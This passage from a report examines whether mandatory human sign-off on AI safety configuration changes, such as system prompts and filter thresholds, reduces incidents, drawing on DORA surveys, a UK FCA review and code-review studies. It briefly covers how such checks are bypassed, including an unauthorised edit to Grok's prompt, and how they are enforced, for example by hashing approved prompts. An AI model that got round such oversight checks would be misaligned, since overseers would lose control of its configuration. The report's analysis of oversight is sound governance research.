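# Does mandatory human sign-off on AI safety configuration changes reduce incidents?

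## What a sign-off requirement is and how it could prevent incidents

An AI system's safety configuration is the set of adjustable settings and written rules that limit what the system does. Staff at the companies that build or deploy the system can change these settings after it is in use. Under a mandatory sign-off rule, a change to the configuration takes effect only after a named person other than its author approves it. Banks have long had a similar rule, the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead, and many software companies have engineers read each other's code before release. Sign-off is meant to prevent incidents, unplanned events where a change causes harm, an outage or behaviour that breaks the organisation's own rules.

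### One edit, from draft to release

On 16 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user message. The new line limited the text between the model's tool calls to 25 words, and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff had tested the line for several weeks and seen no decline on the evaluations they ran. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April. The fault affected quality rather than safety, but an edit that weakened a refusal rule could reach users the same way.

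Without a sign-off rule, an employee can write a configuration change, run whatever tests they think sensible and publish it. Fortune (2025) reported that an employee at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the prompt of the chatbot Grok in this way without asking anyone.

Under a sign-off rule, the employee submits the edit as a proposed change. A reviewer compares the old and new wording, checks the test results, and then approves the edit, asks for alterations or refuses it. Anthropic does not say whether a second person approved the brevity line. If a rule had required approval, the reviewer would have seen a reasonable request for shorter answers, supported by weeks of clean results, and would probably have agreed. Approval alone adds little if the reviewer looks at the same evidence as the employee. Staff found the fault through a wider round of testing, in which they removed lines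 from the prompt to see what each one did. A strict reviewer might have required that testing before release.

### What counts as safety configuration

The main kinds are:

- system prompts;
- filter thresholds, the scores at which an automated filter blocks a request or an answer;
- tool permissions, which fix what files, accounts and programs a system may use, and when it must ask a person first;
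- training settings, such as the data and reward signals that shape a model's behaviour;
- written policies, including usage policies and safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes the risks it tests for and the safeguards it requires.

Written policy states what the company wants, while prompts, thresholds, permissions and training settings are the day-to-day means of getting it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper on content moderation by language models, describes how editing a prompt can shift enforcement without changing the meaning of the underlying policy, because models are sensitive to how a prompt is structured. A company that required approval only for policy changes would miss such an edit. But the paper also points out that fully documenting every minor change creates needless work.

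Safety edits are hard to identify in advance. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Its classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy, and successive versions of a prompt differed by thousands of words. The proportions are rough, because most of the texts were leaks or reconstructions and the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 sample passages. Still, they suggest that a reviewer would often have to find a few sentences about safety in a long technical document. The technical sentences can affect safety too. For example, an instruction about when an assistant may delete files is a safety control.

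Authors may not see their own edits as safety changes. In the software repositories that *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) covers, 59.7% of the updates that changed prompts came with feature development and 18.9% with bug fixes. Someone adding a feature is thinking about that feature, so a rule that relies on authors to flag safety changes will miss some of them.

Approvers also have limited knowledge of the instructions a model receives. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack of instructions from the model's developer, the company deploying it and the user, none of whom sees everything the others have written. An approver at the deploying company therefore judges only one of several layers. The paper's review of 287 papers found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve, and it argues that controlling the text of a prompt does not guarantee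 control over the model's behaviour.

### Who approves, when, and what enforces it

The most common approver in software is a peer, a colleague who does similar work. SLSA, a security standard for software supply chains, sets out a strict version of peer approval. At its highest level for source code, two trusted people must agree to every change before it enters a protected part of the code. SLSA's *Source* requires them to approve the final version, not an earlier draft, and to have a clear view of what the change will do. It allows standing exceptions for trusted bots, which matters more as software agents write more of the changes.

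The approver can also be a senior person. *Learning from Change* (2026) describes a regulated IT organisation where the product owner must approve any change released to live systems and accepts its quality and risks. Staff cancel changes that lack approval. Some organisations use a change advisory board (CAB), a group outside the team making the change. A regulator could in principle approve changes too, as medicines regulators approve drugs before sale. An approver further removed from the author of a change feels less pressure to agree but usually knows less about the details. An AI company also has to divide the work of approval and oversight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists questions to settle, including who approves new tools, who reviews model updates and who owns safety regressions.

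Approval before release can stop a fault from reaching anyone. Review after release lets an urgent fix through, but it can only shorten the damage from a fault and is not strictly sign-off. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of users first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. This can catch a fault before it reaches everyone, and it does not require a second person.

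A written sign-off rule depends on people following it. In May 2025 someone bypassed xAI's review process to alter Grok's prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Software can make the rule harder to bypass. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a company can block any change to a protected branch, the copy of the code from which it releases, until a set number of reviewers approve. It can also have GitHub cancel an approval if the author edits the change afterwards. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that these restrictions do not apply to administrators by default, so a company that wants to include them has to turn that setting on.

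Even a strict gate like this checks only the changes that go through it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes checking the running system too. The company would record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each approved prompt and compare it with the hash of the prompt in use every time the AI agent runs. A mismatch would suspend the agent until someone had reviewed the change. This would catch edits that bypassed sign-off, but it would also cause an outage whenever the register was out of date.

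### Honest mistakes and misconduct

Sign-off is meant to catch honest mistakes and to stop people who intend to do something the organisation forbids. People often conflate these two aims. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder covered both in a 1975 paper on computer security, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*. They wrote that when two different people hold the two keys to a lock, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects.

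A reviewer needs skill, time and the right information to catch a mistake, and a close colleague may be the best person for it. Stopping misconduct depends more on the reviewer's independence. Even an independent reviewer who understands little has some value, because a wrongdoer must deceive or recruit them. The US standards agency NIST tries to secure both expertise and independence in a control on changes to sensitive systems, which myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* reproduces. The two reviewers must have the expertise to judge whether the change is correct, both are accountable for it, and organisations should consider rotating the duty to keep pairs from colluding.

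A sign-off rule that cuts fraud in a bank could leave the rate of honest errors unchanged, so evidence that it prevents one may be of little use in judging whether it prevents the other. Most of the changes that worry AI companies seem to be honest errors, although the Grok edit of May 2025 was unauthorised.

### How approval changes the number of incidents

A simple formula keeps the possible effects apart:

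incidents = number of changes × share faulty × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of faulty changes that the check finds. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 2% are faulty. With no check, the detection rate is zero and the company has 1,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 20 incidents a year. If reviewers find half of the faulty changes, it has 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10. The formula assumes that each undetected fault causes one incident, that all incidents matter equally, and that reviewers get every fault they find fixed.

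Sign-off can help most directly by finding faults, which raises the detection rate. It may also lower the share of changes that are faulty, since an author who expects a critical reader may take more care. And it may reduce the number of changes, because reviewers refuse some risky ones and authors do not propose others. Any of these effects could matter a good deal at a company that makes very many changes. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that engineers at Meta were making thousands of configuration changes a day, more than they made to code, and lists wrong settings among the main causes of incidents in live software.

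Approval also leaves a record, which cannot prevent the first incident but helps staff find its cause and avoid a second. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) recommends that organisations log who changed a system prompt, when and why. A company can keep such a log without requiring approval. SLSA, for example, requires a reliable change history two levels before it requires a second person to review changes.

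A sign-off rule can also make incidents more likely. An author who knows that someone else will check a change may check it less carefully, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Under the formula, sign-off reduces incidents only if the share of faulty changes with sign-off, multiplied by (1 − detection rate), is below the share without it. In the example, the gain disappears if carelessness raises the share of faulty changes from 2% to 4%. Waiting for approval also tempts teams to bundle edits into larger releases, which reduces the number of changes but makes each one harder to read and more likely to contain an error.

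Sign-off can also make incidents last longer, because removing a bad setting is itself a change that needs approval. The formula doesn't capture this because it counts incidents, not their duration. Anthropic's brevity line was live for four days. If its removal had needed three more days of approval, users would have had it for seven. In a related control, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two people when a situation calls for an immediate response. Exempting reversals from sign-off would solve much of the problem, but people could then avoid sign-off by labelling a new change a reversal.

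The detection rate is also likely to be the number a company knows least about. It varies with the fault and with what reviewers can see. In March 2026 Anthropic released a separate change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made the assistant seem forgetful. Several human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own models, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

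### What good evidence would look like

The best evidence would come from a randomised trial, in which a company chose by lot which changes or teams needed approval, and people who did not know the assignment counted the incidents. The next best is a natural experiment, in which a rule starts in one division but not in a similar one, for reasons unrelated to how many incidents either was having. These are hard to find because organisations tend to tighten approval after an unusually bad period, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway. Surveys are weaker evidence, since well-run firms may have both more approvals and fewer incidents without the approvals causing the difference. A single incident is the weakest evidence, because it can show how a fault got past a reviewer, or that nobody reviewed the change, but not how often reviewers catch faults.

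Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study of any of these kinds that measured mandatory sign-off on AI safety settings against incident rates. The closest, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), coded 480 publicly known AI incidents for signs that companies had met their monitoring and reporting duties. Companies had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Of those, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty in the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This comparison does not cover approvals, and part of the gap follows from the method, because how an incident came to light was itself one of the signs of compliance. The paper's own caveats are that companies with internal monitoring may simply be better run, and that problems solved in-house seldom reach a public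 database.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) estimates, in hindsight, that working technical controls would have fully prevented 40 of 52 reported AI incidents. Permission gates were only one of those controls, alongside output filters and monitors. Nobody counted the cases in which a permission gate was in place and failed.

Company surveys report opposite results. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, organisations that build control into their AI systems reported 25% fewer incidents, according to Rallies' *IBM Study*. *Control*, from Box, another seller of business software, reports that leading organisations see more incidents. Both could be true, because a firm that watches its systems closely will notice more failures. Outside counts do not resolve this either. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) points out that cloud operators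 rarely make all their failures public.

Approval rules have not been tested, which is common among AI safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, found little concrete evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient to AI failures work, including keeping humans in the loop. The measured effects of a second approver come from software teams, hospitals, banks and laboratory experiments, and apply here only by analogy. How well they carry over depends partly on the task. A nurse who checks a drug dose can work out the right answer and compare, but someone reviewing a new line in a system prompt often has no right answer to work out and may need to run the model to learn what the line does.

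## Approval boards for technology changes: the DORA surveys and the UK regulator's review

According to Forrester's *The New Change Management*, the classic change advisory board (CAB) meets every two weeks, and an employee who wants to make a change files a request and then appears before the board. Two large sources of evidence on whether such boards prevent incidents are the surveys by DORA, a research programme that studies how companies build and release software, and a 2021 review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Both apply to AI safety settings only by analogy.

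### How DORA measured outside approval

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) is based on a survey of almost 1,000 people about their organisation and the main application they worked on. Most were engineers or managers, and half were in North America. In DevOps, developers and operations staff work closely together and release small changes often.

The researchers defined two kinds of approval process. In a "heavyweight" process, a senior manager or an outside body such as a CAB must approve significant changes. DORA's *Survey Questions* measures this by having respondents rate how strongly they agree with two statements: that a senior manager must approve all significant changes, and that an external body must approve changes to live systems. In a "clear" process, team members know every step from submission to acceptance and are confident they can get a change approved in good time.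 A process can be both heavyweight and clear if everyone understands how the company's strict board works.

DORA then sorted respondents into four performance groups, using four measures. The table shows the typical answer in each group.

| Measure | Elite (20%) | High (23%) | Medium (44%) | Low (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the team releases | Several times a day | Daily to weekly | Weekly to monthly | Monthly to every six months |
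| Time from finished code to release | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a day | A week to a month |
| Change failure rate | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |

Respondents whose organisations had a heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. The researchers also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower change failure rate, its main purpose, and found no evidence that it was.

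The 2.6 figure partly follows from how DORA defined the groups. Two of the four measures are about speed, and a team that waits two weeks for a board can't release several times a day, no matter how few of its changes fail.

The failure-rate result bears more directly on incidents, but DORA measured failure rates in six coarse bands, the lowest of which ran from 0% to 15%. If a board halved a team's failure rate from 10% to 5%, the team's answer would stay the same. The average rate in the UK regulator's data was 1.6%, so nearly any improvement at a similar firm would not show on DORA's scale. The survey could have detected a board that turned very unreliable teams into ordinary ones, but DORA found no sign of that.

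### Earlier findings and a confusing sentence

The 2019 report says earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means organisations with boards had fewer failures, which contradicts the report's argument that boards don't help.

The sentence cites Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, a survey of more than 9,200 people in 110 countries. Performance was lower where an outside body had to approve releases and higher where teams relied on peer review. But outside approval had no effect on the time to restore service and a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes".

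*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by three of the researchers behind these surveys, similarly reports that outside approval was not correlated with the change failure rate, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Accelerate Quotes*. The book draws on the surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

The odd wording probably comes from how DORA scored answers. In the 2019 report's appendix, a failure rate of 0–15% gets the top score of six, so a negative correlation with the score would mean more failures. Similarly, the passage from *Accelerate* says outside approval is negatively correlated with lead time, which literally means faster delivery, but then says it slows things down. If so, the 2019 sentence was meant to link boards with more failures, but the 2014 survey does not support that either. The three publications found no reduction in failures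 from outside approval, and no solid evidence of an increase.

The book links outside approval with slower restoration of service, whereas the 2014 survey found no effect. The book's three extra years of data may explain the difference.

The lack of a link between approval boards and failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 2014 the failure rate did not correlate strongly with any specific practice. Automated testing, version control and monitoring were all associated with better results on other measures, but not on this one. The researchers dropped the failure rate from their overall measure of performance because it did not vary with the other components. Either none of these practices prevents failures, which is hard to believe of automated testing, or the respondents' estimates were too rough to show the effect, in which case they could also have hidden a benefit from boards.

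*Accelerate* also calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Forrester, a technology research firm, objects to people using this work to dismiss approval altogether. It points out that the research compared centralised with decentralised approval and did not test whether a company needs a change process. The 2014 report supports this objection, since it compared outside approval with peer review. DORA itself suggests that a colleague on the same team approve every change, and accepts that no individual should control a process from end to end. For an AI company, the surveys therefore bear on who should approve an edit to a system prompt, but do not support letting its author publish it alone.

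### How waiting makes releases larger

DORA suggests that boards might do harm because waiting for approval makes teams release more changes at once. If a team finishes one change each working day and its board meets every two weeks, ten changes will be waiting at each meeting, and the team is likely to release them together.

If each change has a 1.6% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that a batch of ten contains at least one bad change is:

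1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰ ≈ 0.15, or 15%

This calculation assumes that 16 out of 1,000 changes would be faulty however the team released them. Released one at a time, they would cause 16 bad releases out of 1,000. In batches of ten, they would cause about 15 bad releases out of 100, because two faults would occasionally fall in the same batch. Batching therefore raises the failure rate per release about ninefold but barely changes the number of bad releases. This complicates DORA's own results, because DORA asks respondents what percentage of changes cause trouble, and someone whose team releases in batches may count each batch as one change. That team would report a higher failure rate than a team with equally good work and smaller releases.

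The main drawback of a batch appears after something goes wrong. Engineers know where to look if they made only one change, but finding the faulty one among ten may take four rounds of testing, even if each test halves the suspects. Reversing the whole batch can restore service sooner, but it also removes nine good changes, some of which may be fixes for other problems. Changes that are harmless alone can also conflict, and ten changes make 45 possible pairs.

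Prompt edits seem especially prone to this. If a company released ten edits together and its assistant began refusing harmless medical questions, staff might have to remove the edits one by one and rerun their tests each time, much as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code's prompt.

DORA tested the hypothesis that more approvals slow releases, which leads to larger batches and more failures. It reports that the data supported this hypothesis but gives no figure. Its current guidance describes a vicious cycle in which managers respond to a failure by adding approvals, the approvals lengthen the wait, and the resulting larger batches cause new failures.

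Delay causes the problem here, and requiring a second person's approval need not add much of it. If an approver answers within an hour, the team can still release changes one at a time. Even a board that meets every two weeks could approve ten changes and have the team release them separately, pausing to watch the results of each. That would remove most of the difficulty of identifying which change caused an incident, though changes would still have to wait for the board to meet.

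### Do boards cause poor performance?

The surveys can't settle whether approval boards make teams perform worse or whether organisations that already perform poorly are more likely to set up boards. The 2019 report notes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding heavier approvals. If so, boards will be most common where failures were already common, so they will look harmful even if they help.

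The distortion can be large. Suppose teams with old, fragile systems have a failure rate of 12%, and teams with modern systems have a rate of 4%. Managers require board approval only for the fragile teams, and the boards catch a quarter of the faulty changes, which lowers those teams' rate to 9%. A researcher who then surveys all the teams will find a failure rate of 9% with boards and 4% without. The boards will appear to have more than doubled the failure rate, even though they reduced it by a quarter.

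To rule this out, DORA would have had to follow the same teams before and after they gained or lost a board, but each person answered its 2019 survey only once. The analysis adjusted for industry and for very large organisations, but not for how often a team's changes had failed before its board existed. The arrows in the report's diagrams therefore show correlations that fit the researchers' theory, although DORA invites readers to read them as "drives" or "impacts".

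The sample adds to the uncertainty because it was not random. DORA recruited people through email lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, then asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that respondents probably work at organisations that already know about DevOps and perhaps practise some of it. The report's stated 3% margin of error would suit only a random sample of this size. Each respondent described both the approval process and the team's performance, so someone frustrated by a board may have judged both harshly. The statistical evidence for a link between approval and delivery performance was also weaker than for most other links in the model. It passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, whereas most of the others passed a threshold of 0.1%.

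Some of the researchers also advocated DevOps. Jez Humble, a co-author of the 2014 report, wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014) that the data proved "definitively" that DevOps strategies work. A survey of this kind cannot prove that, though the advice may still be right.

Forrester's research is more favourable to change management as a whole. Effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with good availability (systems staying up and running). Sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, had no correlation with availability, business results or the change failure rate, possibly because boards give so much attention to routine changes that they have too little left for dangerous ones. But the positive finding may be partly circular. If respondents judged their own process, those at firms with few outages would naturally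 have called it effective. The lack of correlation for boards could also hide a modest benefit, if less reliable firms are the ones that send everything to a board.

Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), a separate survey, has a similar problem. It found that change management was most effective at firms whose approval processes were less rigid and much less manual. These firms also emphasised automated testing, release and risk reduction. Any of these could explain the result, and a company that relaxed its approvals without automating might do worse.

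### What DORA has measured since 2019

DORA does not seem to have repeated its test of outside approval, and its current guidance still rests on the 2019 report. DORA's 2022 *Survey Questions* has no item about boards, although it asks how established it is that two trusted people approve every change, which is close to the rule in the SLSA security standard. In 2023 DORA asked how long code review takes, and in 2024 it also asked how long a team waits between proposing a change and getting approval. These questions measure delay, but they can't separate teams that need an outside body's approval from teams that don't.

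DORA has turned to AI tools that write code. According to DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*, a software vendor's summary, every 25% increase in AI adoption predicted a 7.2% drop in delivery stability in the 2024 data. The suggested cause was again batch size, since developers with AI tools put more code into each change.

Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DX Coach reports that this time AI use was associated with higher throughput, but the problem with stability remained. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, conclude that AI helps strong teams improve and makes weak ones struggle more. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes that good engineering protects teams in this way. In the organisations it studied, the volume of work rose and quality fell at every later stage, including review,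 testing and live use.

DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts the tools, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026). If a company also went from 1,000 changes a year to 1,500, its failures would rise from 50 to 90. Its approvers would have 50% more changes to review, each more likely to be faulty and probably longer. DORA's findings on approval boards predate this shift, so a company now has more reason to want changes checked, but also more reason to worry about how long they wait for approval.

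### The UK regulator's review of a million changes

The FCA supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK. Its review, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019, and also used questionnaires and workshops. It has an advantage over the surveys because it draws its failure rates from changes and incidents at the firms. According to the FCA's published summary, failed technology changes account for a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and markets.

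Out-Law News' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for changes that firms classed as major and 1.5% for emergency changes. These figures are not comparable with the much higher 46–60% that DORA's low performers reported, because the FCA's total probably includes a great deal of routine upkeep, while DORA asked people to estimate a rate for one main application.

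Summaries of the review also give several incident totals. Out-Law News reports 13,767 incidents caused by changes and says 14% of them affected customers, or about 80 such incidents per firm. These figures imply a sample of about 24 firms. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, or 840,000 across 24 firms. Dividing 13,767 incidents by the 1.6% rate gives a similar number, about 860,000. So the published rate seems to be based on somewhat fewer than the full million changes, perhaps because some firms could not match their incidents to changes.

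Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) mentions 20,000 incidents resulting from change as well as the 13,767, without explaining the difference. Only the smaller number fits the failure rate. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall cite nearly 1,000 incidents, but these are the "material" ones that firms reported to the FCA in 2019. Changes caused 17% of them.

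Major changes caused about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents. Their failure rate of 3.8% implies that firms made about 68,000 major changes. Roughly 8% of changes therefore produced 19% of incidents, so it makes sense to review major changes most closely. But a board that reviewed only major changes and caught every remaining fault in them would still have left more than 11,000 incidents. An AI company that reserves sign-off for changes it considers important faces the same limit, and risky small changes may be harder to recognise.

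The high failure rate of major changes does not show that boards make changes more likely to fail. Firms send changes to boards because the changes are complicated. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that people at the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and on the difficulty of breaking large changes into smaller parts.

The result for emergency changes is more surprising, since urgent work leaves little time for checking. The FCA was unsure of the reason but, according to Simmons & Simmons, suggested that staff are more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident is already open. In the second case, staff may record a failed fix as part of the original incident, so the true rate could be higher than 1.5%. Even so, the figure doesn't suggest that urgent fixes fail unusually often, which is mildly reassuring for a company that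 wants to let staff reverse a harmful setting without waiting for approval.

The review also found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents from change. This is the closest it comes to evidence for formal oversight. But governance covers much more than approval boards, and firms with new arrangements may have introduced them after a run of failures. Staff may also need a year to learn a new process, which would fit DORA's finding that a clearly understood process goes with better performance.

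The DORA surveys and the FCA review agree on release size. Firms that released changes more often had higher success rates, and the FCA recommended smaller, more frequent releases. Most firms changed their core systems only between once a month and once a quarter, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021). The firms that released frequently also differed in other ways. Of those releasing at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process. The FCA found no single measure that made changes more likely to succeed, Out-Law News reports.

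### What a 90% approval rate shows

The FCA had doubts about approval boards because they rejected so few changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and at some firms the board rejected none. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes this as a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". Most firms had told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess and approve major changes, but Osborne Clarke suspects they were overconfident.

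A high approval rate is weak evidence that a board is ineffective, because most changes are sound. If 4% of proposed changes were faulty, a board that never made a mistake would approve 96% of them. A board that approved only half would reject many sound changes.

The FCA's figures leave room for very different boards. Imagine one that reviews 1,000 major changes, approves 900 and refuses 100. If 3.8% of the approved changes fail, about 34 faulty changes got through. What matters then is how many of the 100 refused changes would have failed:

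| Faulty changes among the 100 refused | Faulty changes in total | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no better than chance) | 38 | About 10% |
| 50 | 84 | About 60% |
| 100 | 134 | About 75% |

A board that approves 90% of changes could therefore be nearly useless, or it could be stopping three-quarters of the faults. It is hard to tell which, because refused changes are not deployed and so nobody sees whether they would have failed.

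The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. If their firms' major changes failed at about the average rate, roughly one in 26 caused an incident after the board had approved it. These boards could still have prevented incidents by asking for more testing or a better plan for reversing a change before approving it, or by moving two changes apart so that they didn't collide. The FCA suggested that boards might act more as "flight control" than as a source of assurance, and coordination is one of the jobs that DORA would leave to them.

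The rejection count also leaves out the extra care engineers take, and the risky changes they hold back, because they expect questions. If this deterrent were strong enough, a board might have nothing to reject. The effect can be large where people have a reason to take bad risks. At one bank, a mandatory second check on loans was associated with far fewer defaults, even though the checkers approved about 80% of applications. But loan officers can gain from approving a bad loan, while engineers seldom gain from a faulty release, so the threat of review may affect behavior less in software.

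Social loafing would work in the opposite direction. The FCA's data can't show which effect was stronger, because the published summaries don't compare similar changes with and without a board. An AI company could learn more from counting the proposals that authors changed or withdrew after a reviewer's question than from its approval rate. It could also put some prompt edits with known faults into the queue to see how many the approvers catch.

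## Code review: what a second engineer catches

The usual alternative to an approval board is code review, in which a second engineer reads each change before it joins the shared code. DORA recommends this kind of peer review over boards. Companies often keep prompts and settings in the same repositories as code, so a rule requiring sign-off on those changes would probably work much like code review. Still, most studies of review cover ordinary programs, so they apply to AI safety settings only by analogy.

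### How a pull request gets approved

An engineer who finishes a change submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes the review process in Gerrit, a code review tool. The engineer invites reviewers, the tool appoints people who know that part of the software, or colleagues volunteer. Reviewers comment on the changed lines, the engineer replies or uploads a new version, and the reviewers look again. Each reviewer gives a score showing whether they agree with the change and how confident they are. Separately, a colleague or a program tests whether the change works and breaks nothing else. A team can set Gerrit to merge a change only after at least one reviewer and one tester have approved it.

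Code review doesn't need a meeting, so it avoids the long waits and large batches that boards can cause. But a teammate may share the author's assumptions and may not want to hold up a colleague's work.

### Does well-reviewed code have fewer defects?

McIntosh and colleagues studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a folder of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They estimated how this number varied with review coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed. They adjusted for the component's size, its earlier defects, the number of people working on it and other factors.

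Higher review coverage was associated with fewer defects in all four releases, but significantly so in only two, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK 5.10.0. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component once coverage fell below 60%, and at least two below 6%. These effects may be smaller than they sound because the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, counting 0.1 defects as one.

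The paper's raw numbers also allow a simpler comparison, between components with 100% coverage and the rest:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a later defect | Other components with a later defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

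Only Qt 5.1.0 shows a large difference in favour of review, but review coverage was not significant in that release once the model adjusted for other factors. The release's less-reviewed components probably differed in other ways, such as having more occasional contributors, which strongly predicted defects in every release. In ITK, the fully reviewed components did worse, perhaps because developers took more care over the parts they expected to cause trouble.

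Nine Qt components had many defects and review coverage of 10% or less. Their coverage was low because engineers had started the work in an experimental area with lax review rules. Experimental code might have had more defects anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the low coverage caused them.

How people reviewed also seemed to matter. Among fully reviewed components, those where more changes went through without discussion had more defects in all three releases with enough data. The largest estimate was for self-approval, where a change's author is the only person to approve it. Qt 5.0.0 components in which authors approved at least 84% of changes themselves had an estimated five additional defects. This is the paper's most relevant measure because a mandatory sign-off rule forbids self-approval, but it was significant in only one release. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code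 Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the study, added reviewers' expertise and again found a significant link with quality.

### The replication

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. It concluded that review measures added almost nothing to the explanation of defects. For Qt 5.0, the model explained about 62% of the variation in defects between components with review measures and 61% without them. The results for review also changed from release to release and depended on which of several overlapping variables the researchers kept.

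They then built a Bayesian network, a model that maps how factors depend on one another. In the combined data, only earlier defects, component size and the number of occasional contributors were directly linked to later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, which could explain why a lack of discussion looked harmful in the original study.

A simple count of reviews can be misleading. In Chrome 39, folders with 36 or more reviews had a 70% chance of a later defect, compared with 18% for folders with fewer than ten. Developers were changing the heavily reviewed folders more often, which presumably led to both more reviews and more mistakes.

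The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. McIntosh told Krutauz and colleagues that review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation than traditional measures such as size. The replication also has no measure of coverage, so it tests whether more thorough review helps, not whether any review is better than none. Adjusting for earlier defects can also hide part of the benefit of review. If careless reviewers let those defects through, the model attributes the later trouble to the defects rather than to the reviewing.

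Chrome requires review of every change, the closest these studies come to a mandatory sign-off rule. Depending on the release, 29% to 42% of its folders still had a defect reported after release. Compulsory review leaves many defects in place, but without a comparable browser that didn't require it, nobody can tell how many it removed.

### What reviewers notice and what they miss

Much of what reviewers find has little to do with incidents. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) analysed nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students. About 75% of the defects found made the code harder to understand or change, for example through unclear names, but did not affect what the software did. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar split in more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review. At Microsoft,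 programmers ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of a sample of 570 review comments dealt with defects. Most of those pointed out simple logic errors, and five concerned security.

At the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed, only about a fifth of the 388 findings were faults in how the software worked, but that still came to eight or nine per review, in code that its programmers had already tried out. Each review covered between 10 and 150 hours of programming, however, and a reviewer of a one-line prompt edit has far less to find.

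Researchers have to plant a fault to measure how often reviewers detect one, because a count of what reviewers find leaves out what they miss. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 146 people, most of them working software developers, reviewed a code change without knowing the purpose of the study. The change contained an ordinary bug and a security flaw. For 80 of the reviewers, the flaw was SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. For the other 66, it was a less familiar failure to check user input. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained one, and asked them to look again.

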